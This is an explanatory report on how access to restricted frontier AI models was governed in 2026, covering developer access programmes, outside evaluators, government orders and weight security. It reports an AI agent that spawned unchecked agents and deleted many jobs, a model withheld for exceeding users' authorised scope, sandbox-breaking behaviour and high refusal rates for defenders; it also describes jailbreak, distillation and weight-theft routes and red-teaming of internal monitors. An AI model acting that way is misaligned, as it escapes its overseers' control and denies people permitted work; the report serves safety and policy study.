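# Who may handle a restricted frontier AI model, and under what authority

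## What is a restricted frontier model, and who is involved in handling one?

A restricted frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, but only selected users can access it because its developer or a government has kept it from general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique of current US policy from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model that counts as frontier this year may therefore no longer qualify next year.

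The practice drew wide attention in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners instead of selling it to the public. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, says the company limited availability because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has since made similar choices, and the US government has intervened in the decisions of both companies. People cite various grounds for these restrictions and interventions: a developer's ownership of its model, the developer's contracts, an executive order of June 2026, export control law, procurement law, and the statutes of other countries. The word "access" is also confusing, because people use it for arrangements that have little in common.

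### Custody, use and authorisation

An analyst at a bank might use a restricted frontier model to check the bank's payment software for flaws. She types a prompt, attaches some code, and a few minutes later receives a list of suspected bugs. The model runs in a cloud provider's data centre rather than at the bank, and its developer controls the weights. In this example, a government official has approved the bank as a user.

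Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, together with the architecture (the design that fixes how the numbers combine), can run the model on suitable hardware without any filters the developer had put around it. The analyst has only remote access, which means she sends prompts to a model on someone else's servers and receives its answers. The developer can end her access the same day, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights that has leaked.

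Custody means possession or administrative control of the weights and of the systems that run them. In the example, the developer has custody. The cloud provider's position is less clear, since it owns the machines. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* lists several ways to reach the faster mode of Anthropic's newest models: a Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages, another that Google manages, and a Microsoft service that Anthropic hosts. A customer can tell roughly who runs each service from those labels, but not who could copy the weights, and outsiders have no way to check.

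Use means sending the model a prompt, as the analyst does. Authorisation is a decision, by someone who claims the power to make it, that a person or body may hold or use the model. When the official approves the bank, that claim might rest on a statute, on a voluntary arrangement with the developer, or only on the developer's wish to stay on good terms with Washington. The approval does not give the bank the model's weights, and on its own it does not oblige the developer to accept the bank as a customer.

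A company can have custody of a model that some of its own employees are not authorised to use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic still held the weights, but in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it counted its own foreign employees among the people it had to shut out.

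The parties also have to settle who stores the record of the conversation. The bank will care a great deal about this, because the analyst's prompts may describe weaknesses in a live payment system. In June, Anthropic announced that it would retain all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to help it catch misuse, a policy that was unpopular with business customers. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that in November the company began letting these customers keep the 30-day record on their own servers, where automated checks look for signs of cyberattack. Alerts go to both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic says it cannot access the data behind them.

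### One model, two products

Safeguards are the classifiers, refusals and monitoring that limit what users can obtain from a model. A developer can use them to sell a model to everyone while still restricting it.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through its partner programme, Project Glasswing. Anthropic described the two as the same underlying model. The difference between them is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a Fable request as touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt at distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 writes the reply and the user gets a notice. Anthropic lifts the cybersecurity safeguards for Glasswing partners. If the bank's analyst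 asks Fable for a working exploit, Opus 4.8 should answer her, whereas Mythos would answer the same request itself. She would notice no difference on most other work. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 per cent of Fable sessions involved no such handover, and Anthropic said Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions.

The less an official trusts the filters, the more reason they have to treat Fable and Mythos alike. An external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round the safeguards across a broad range of requests. But Anthropic conceded that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a brief testing window. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up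 from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards, such as monitoring, to catch.

Mythos also comes in more than one configuration. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones, the reverse of what Glasswing partners get. The arrangement continued after version 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, again presents the pair as one model, and organisations apply for Mythos through a cyber or a life sciences verification programme. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), enterprise customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. The bank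 could therefore use Mythos to examine its payment software without being approved to prompt the model freely.

The developer can also move the boundary by retuning a classifier. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The company judges the newer safeguards to be just as robust.

OpenAI similarly gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August, which Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) identifies as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, only certain partners got the model's most advanced cyber capabilities. Developers therefore often restrict a configuration of a model and sell the rest.

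### Why developers hold models back

Frontier models are restricted mainly because they can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws (flaws the defender does not yet know about) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. GPT-5.6 Sol reached High, the level below Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on the day of GPT-6 Astra's release that it was the company's first Critical model.

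Those are a company's ratings of its own products. AISI published an outside measurement on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that testers have a model attack. It imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not plant a way in. The models began on a Linux machine with network access but no login credentials. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the administrator's password for the research domain. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in all of its runs.

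Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These costs would deter very few people with a motive.

Progress since spring has been quick. AISI first tested a Mythos-class model in April (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved that range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Neither network had defences comparable to Zero Energy's.

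The December result still needs some discounting. No human defenders were watching, and AISI had switched off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so AISI treats the runs as starting from assumed compromise. Because the runs did not test a full attack from start to finish, and used a simulated office network rather than "many hardened real-world critical systems", they do not independently establish OpenAI's Critical rating. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Both views can be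 right, because the test was easier than AISI intended and the models might still do better with larger budgets or a human steering them.

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which is the most important test condition for questions of access. The result is evidence about what someone could do with the weights or an unfiltered version, but only weak evidence about the Astra that an ordinary subscriber uses. It therefore supports guarding weights and vetting the users of permissive versions more than it supports keeping a well-filtered product off the market.

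Developers give some users access because defenders want the same skill. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of the Firefox browser. Restricting access gives such defenders a head start, though perhaps a short one. Haigh, citing AISI, said open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were four to six months behind the frontier and expected them to reach capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

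Developers also restrict models for reasons other than cyber capability. Anthropic worries about well-resourced groups that want help with dangerous biology. OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September over its conduct. The company says in Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) that the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of what users had authorised.

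### The parties

Six kinds of party appear repeatedly in the disputes of 2026. The right-hand column lists the authority each usually cites, though courts or lawyers may well disagree with that claim to authority.

| Party | What it handles | Authority it usually cites |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the safeguards and the list of admitted users | Ownership of the model; its contracts and terms of use |
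| Cloud host | The servers, and under some arrangements the running of the service | Its contract with the developer |
| Customer | Prompts and answers, and sometimes the stored record of both | Its contract with the developer or host; admission to a verification programme |
| Outside evaluator | Remote access before release, at times with safeguards off | An agreement with the developer |
| US agencies | Early testing, limits on foreign access, and their own purchases | The June 2026 executive order; export control law; procurement law |
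| Foreign governments | Remote access or test access, where they can get it | The developer's consent; their own statutes |

Some bodies belong in two rows, such as AISI, which is both an outside evaluator and an arm of a foreign government. AISI, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that another foreign body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lost access when the June restrictions took effect, while some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview.

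US agencies also act independently of one another. Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's models. The Defense Department, in a separate dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. The public often cannot learn who the customers are. OpenAI gave the government details of its first GPT-5.6 partners but did not disclose their names, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

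### Chronology, April to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | AISI |
| 2 June | President Trump issues Executive Order 14409, on voluntary review of frontier models | Harris and Cho |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic disables them for all customers | Anthropic |
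| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners; Anthropic says it may restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations | TechCentral |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Harris and Cho |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its voluntary framework and does not publish it | Center for American Progress |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California strikes down one supply-chain risk designation of Anthropic | Harris and Cho |
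| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical cyber level | OpenAI |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation | Harris and Cho |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two Astra models solved Zero Energy | AISI |

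## Whom may a developer admit by its own decision?

If Anthropic turned away the bank whose analyst wants to check its payment software, the bank would have little legal ground to complain. Anthropic holds the weights and sells access as a service, and US law generally lets a business choose its customers. The Supreme Court stated this rule in 1919, in *United States v. Colgate & Co.*, with an exception for a company trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A developer therefore needs no special statute to withhold a model, and it can write conditions into its contracts with the customers it accepts. OpenAI tells applicants to its cyber programme that neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees access.

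The White House has taken the same position in public. In July an official told CNBC that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. But the CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also cites two people who said the administration had begun to dictate which organisations got the latest models.

Sanctions law sets the firmest limit on whom a developer may admit. A US company generally may not serve anyone on the Treasury Department's list of blocked persons, even an applicant who would pass a security review. Export law can also exclude particular users, as when the June directive made Anthropic shut out its own foreign employees.

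Competition law would probably give a rejected applicant little help. US courts seldom order a company to deal with a rival. A security firm that Anthropic refused would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it, which is hard while OpenAI sells a similar service. Developers would be easier to challenge if they agreed among themselves whom to exclude, because *Colgate* protects only a company that decides alone.

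Developers also make public promises about access. Anthropic said in April that it would report within 90 days on what its partners had learned, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. A customer can usually enforce such a promise only if it is in the customer's contract, and regulators can act mainly when a promise misleads buyers. Otherwise, the company can change it.

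### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself picked the first members of its partner programme. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Mythos Preview. Open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate programme, but everyone else had to wait for an invitation. The AI vendor WaveSpeed looked for a sign-up page or waiting list and found neither.

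Members could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic expected them to look for vulnerabilities, examine compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks that reveal a system's weak points). It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. By November, the newer Mythos 5.2 started at $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

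The first contracts also required members to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said members had wanted this rule because they feared exposing sensitive flaws and becoming targets. In May Anthropic changed the terms so that members could share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies and the public, as long as they gave software makers time to fix the flaws. Quartz (2026) links the change to pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei that no contract should stop a company from warning others about urgent cyber risks, although Anthropic had begun telling partners about the new terms the week before his letter.

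On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Their common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included power, water and healthcare companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access. Every new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government before the expansion, so officials had some influence on the programme even before the June directive.

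The directive arrived ten days later. Anthropic then had to work out which of its roughly 200 organisations could keep access to Mythos Preview, and Constantin noted that Anthropic had not published its criteria.

In August, Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5's cyber capabilities through its security partners' products and its own Claude Security. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers.

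### From invitation to application

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which now covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. The bank would probably start with Defense Access, which covers incident response, malware analysis and checking suspected vulnerabilities. Its staff would need Red Team Access to test the bank's own systems by attacking them. Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure. Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing members into this third tier.

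An organisation applying for any tier gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and the person applying needs a government photo ID. A Defense Access applicant also attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, the applicant must attest to background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, and provide evidence of its testing work. Anthropic says it prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. Outsiders cannot tell how often Anthropic checks the security controls that applicants attest to.

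The upper tiers also limit the number of approved users, to 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose their relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and infrastructure. A security company that wants to use Mythos for clients needs separate approval for each service. It can have its own staff operate the model and give clients finished reports. At the Defense level, it can build a product whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

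Anthropic's data retention rule normally applies to members, though organisations that are already exempt can remain so for internal work. The option to store the records on a customer's own servers was still not generally available in early December. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service could not join the programme because Bedrock could not support human review of automated safety alerts.

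Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Under that wording, Anthropic alone decides whether a violation has happened.

The scheme is much more open than Glasswing was in April. Anthropic's product page describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations, but under the more detailed programme rules, individual researchers can also get Defense Access, and there is a way for people on the paid Pro plan to use Mythos. Anthropic no longer decides alone who gets Specialized Access, the top tier. It reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government" and does not explain whether officials can block an applicant.

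### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI's June guide, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, describes the programme as the governance model for Daybreak, the company's wider cyber defence initiative. At the time, a verified user could get GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards, but needed further approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model.

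In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is for defensive work such as code review and incident response. Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and it launched with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The tiers differ because OpenAI restricts its models in two ways. Separate filters screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol but left the trained refusals. To measure the effect, OpenAI compiled a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them and the Blue version 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent, up from 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

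Blue therefore relaxes the limits on the most dangerous requests only slightly. But the figures come from OpenAI's own test and do not measure how often Blue users get refusals during routine defensive work. Axios reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across frontier models.

What a tier permits depends on the model. In late November, Blue users still had standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and only Red approval relaxed them. Users needed another approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI leaves the relaxed settings off by default, so an administrator has to enable them for selected staff or projects.

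Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and completing every step does not guarantee approval. Organisations describe their security work and the account they intend to use. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that these checks will not prevent all misuse.

OpenAI's contract gives it more discretion than Anthropic's published rules give Anthropic. Under the participant terms in use in August, OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including ending access without a refund, and it does not have to allege a violation. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's liability without the usual cap on what the customer owes. Customers also promise not to help sanctioned entities.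 A government version of the programme forbids offensive operations.

Neither developer lets members resell their access. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for companies that want to build Daybreak models into products. It reviews each proposal and helps the partner build the safeguards.

| | Project Glasswing, April to October | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, December | OpenAI's Daybreak, November |
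|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations Anthropic invited, mostly operators or maintainers of critical software; some open-source maintainers by application | Individuals and organisations for Defense; organisations only for Red Team and Specialized | Individuals and organisations for Blue; organisations for Red, with rare exceptions |
| How the developer checks identity | Anthropic's own selection; security requirements before entry for the June group | Photo ID, business registration, attested security controls; evidence of testing work for Red Team | ID check and hardware key for individuals; review of identity, trust and intended use; stronger checks for Red |
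| Which safeguards it relaxes | Cyber safeguards | Cyber safeguards, by tier; biology safeguards stay on | Cyber refusals, by tier and model |
| Who can revoke access | Anthropic | Anthropic, if it sees a policy violation | OpenAI, whenever it considers this necessary |

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator needs different access than a customer does. The bank wants Mythos to find bugs in its payment software, whereas an evaluator wants to know what the model might do wrong and whether the developer would notice. The evaluator may therefore need unfinished versions of the model, training records and conversations with staff. It also needs to be able to publish unfavorable findings about the developer.

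Evaluators used to get much less time. OpenAI gave outside teams early versions of GPT-5 to test. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the time allowed for a number of releases. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in 2025.

On 12 September Amodei promised to place evaluators inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's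 findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions publicly without revealing the redacted text.

METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest will need its approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October Anthropic was still working out an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic has therefore carried out Amodei's promise for one organisation and has only started on the others.

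METR has published reviews of two sections of the August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November, but its list does not show whether the embedded team wrote them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Reviews of single sections fit his description of a team that can examine only part of the company's work, though they may still find serious problems in that part.

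Anthropic chose METR, so METR's independence is also open to question. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its assessments, although developers provide access and free model usage. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's money to survive, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to do this work. The best protection against that dependence is the right to publish without a veto, but earlier in October Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

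OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gets selected models, including some unreleased ones, along with training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions. It will assess whether a model could covertly work against its developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it.
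- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks).
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs on models late in their training.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them at OpenAI during training.

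Depending on the assignment, evaluators may also see source code, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers responsible. Goodfire is more like a research contractor than an auditor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish its findings. ITPro reports no promise from OpenAI on vetoes comparable to Anthropic's. METR's earlier work at OpenAI suggests that such access can be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses.

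Outside testing can also cause accidents. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, a testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has since said it will review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and when a test must stop. An evaluator that receives a model without its filters therefore needs some of the same security controls as a Red Team customer.

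### The White House accord

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, committed to outside assessment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA carries a Reuters summary of the White House statement, which names SpaceX, xAI's parent, instead of xAI. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for controls that check whether its models enter digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date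 to review compliance, which is a softer commitment than the others.

An auditor under the accord may not have METR's freedom at Anthropic. The developer hires the auditor, and the White House summary does not mention a right to publish. None of the December milestones concerns the choice of customers, so a developer could meet them all and still admit or refuse the bank for any reason.

### The case for and against company discretion

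The developer knows things about its model that an outside official would struggle to guess. For example, an official who heard that Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol might have wanted to limit it to a handful of users, but OpenAI had measured in its August test how little the change affected the most dangerous requests. Developers can also see how a member uses the model, and can adjust one customer's safeguards without changing anyone else's. However, outsiders usually have to take such measurements on trust, which weakens the case for letting developers decide.

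Companies can also decide quickly. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) ran into a block on Claude and had Anthropic's approval three hours later. Anthropic now aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions have been running late. It sets no target for Specialized Access, which it reviews with the government, and warns of a longer wait. The government's involvement probably explains some of that delay, but these applications are also the riskiest, and a careful company would take longer over them even if it were deciding alone.

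The commercial objection is that developers compete with the firms they vet. Anthropic, for example, sells a code scanner called Claude Security. A rival that wanted to build a scanner on Mythos would have to describe its product to Anthropic and wait for approval, and could not yet let its customers prompt the model. Anthropic has a plausible safety reason for the limit on customers, since people who reach the model through another company's product would be harder for it to vet. But the limit also protects Anthropic's business, and a refused rival cannot tell which reason mattered more.

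Early access also favoured large companies. Glasswing began with some of the biggest technology firms and the largest US bank, and VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* names Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY and Citi among the participants in OpenAI's programme. Quartz reports that community and regional banks without Mythos received findings second-hand from banks that had it. There was a reasonable case for this, because a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who runs it. The advantage has shrunk, at least for defensive work, now that individuals can apply to both programmes, but it persists in the higher tiers. An established testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with one piece of evidence, such as full membership of an international forum of incident response teams. A small firm without such evidence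 must show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work.

The strongest objection is that mistaken refusals may be hard to correct. Someone whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application. OpenAI's published guidance directs people with problems to its support team, which may not be able to help. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being told that OpenAI could not verify them. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, and the cause may have been a software fault. The researcher could turn to a competitor because they already had access to Anthropic's programme, but an applicant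 whom both companies refuse does not have that option.

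## Who may hold the model itself, and how must they guard it?

Even if Anthropic approved the bank for every tier of its cyber programme, the bank would not receive a copy of Mythos. The people with custody of the weights are some of the developer's staff, possibly some of its cloud hosts' staff, and perhaps people in secure government facilities. They are far fewer than the people who can use the model.

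A thief who stole the bank analyst's password could use Mythos only until Anthropic closed the account, but one who copied the weights could keep running the model elsewhere, without the classifiers. Refusals learned in training take more work to remove, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them by training the model further. The copy would keep working, though it would lose value as newer models overtook it.

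Remote access can also leak a model's abilities through distillation. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's second risk report, Anthropic counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to make another model better at risky tasks in coding, cyber offence or biology. Anthropic rewrites some of its model's visible reasoning to make transcripts less useful for training, but it calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate bypass. A distilled model only imitates the original, and the developer may notice the traffic while the attacker is collecting it. Anthropic expects thieves to find the weights more tempting as it closes these easier routes.

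### The developer's own systems

A developer's staff must be able to run the model, and its researchers must be able to change the model's weights to train it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first in the series, lists ten controls on the company's systems. To access the weights, an employee needs a device that Anthropic manages and has approved, as well as a second employee's agreement. The systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. They should also stop anyone from saving the weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

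Another control relies on the size of the weights, which run to several terabytes. Suppose an intruder wants to send out two terabytes. At 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes less than half an hour. If the network caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits a second, it takes almost two days, which gives the security team time to notice. (These speeds are only an illustration.)

The August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not say which six.

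Employment contracts bind staff, and stealing a trade secret is a federal crime. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights but lets them choose the level of security. Anthropic's compliance framework from December 2025 covers this. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that would class any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

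Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers its controls aim to withstand. It defines them as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. Those are the employees best placed to copy the model. The second-person rule makes theft harder for them, but two colleagues could still work together to steal the model.

Employees can also pass their access on to AI agents. ai.rud.is describes a case in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm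 this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from running without permission checks, although its monitoring still misses some employees and some use of sensitive clusters. It aims to have central records of all critical development work by January 2027.

Practice elsewhere may be looser. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still stored on developers' research hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects companies to increasingly confine them to data centres.

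### Cloud hosts

In February, customers could use Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best model, through Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as well as directly from Anthropic. A machine has to load a model's weights to run it, so whoever operates the machine nearly has custody of them. The contract between developer and host should specify which of the host's staff may access the weights, but these contracts are not public.

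Hardware can also protect the weights from a host. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that in February the company was considering a study of whether this method could work throughout a model's development. In April it chose two other security projects instead. The proposal suggests that Anthropic did not yet use confidential computing everywhere, though it may use it in places.

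Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a host that runs Fable for the public has the restricted model's weights on its machines. Limiting Mythos to selected users reduces the number of people who can prompt it without safeguards, but not the number of places where someone could steal the weights.

Anthropic warns that this exposure will grow as it uses computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others. It is also building its own data centres, where it will have to supply the guards and locks itself. In October it added physical security and platform security to its goals.

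### Contractors and the April incident

Outside vendors supply Anthropic with contractors who converse with its models and give feedback on the answers. These contractors need remote access to the models but have no obvious reason to hold the weights. They work under the vendor's rules, and the vendor's contract with Anthropic should in turn bind the vendor. Until at least April 2026, Anthropic also relied on the vendors to vet the contractors.

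That month, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had used Mythos Preview without permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) relays the account in the August report. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a vendor-side platform to reach models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, which was running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The company says nobody took model weights, reached customer data or entered its core networks.

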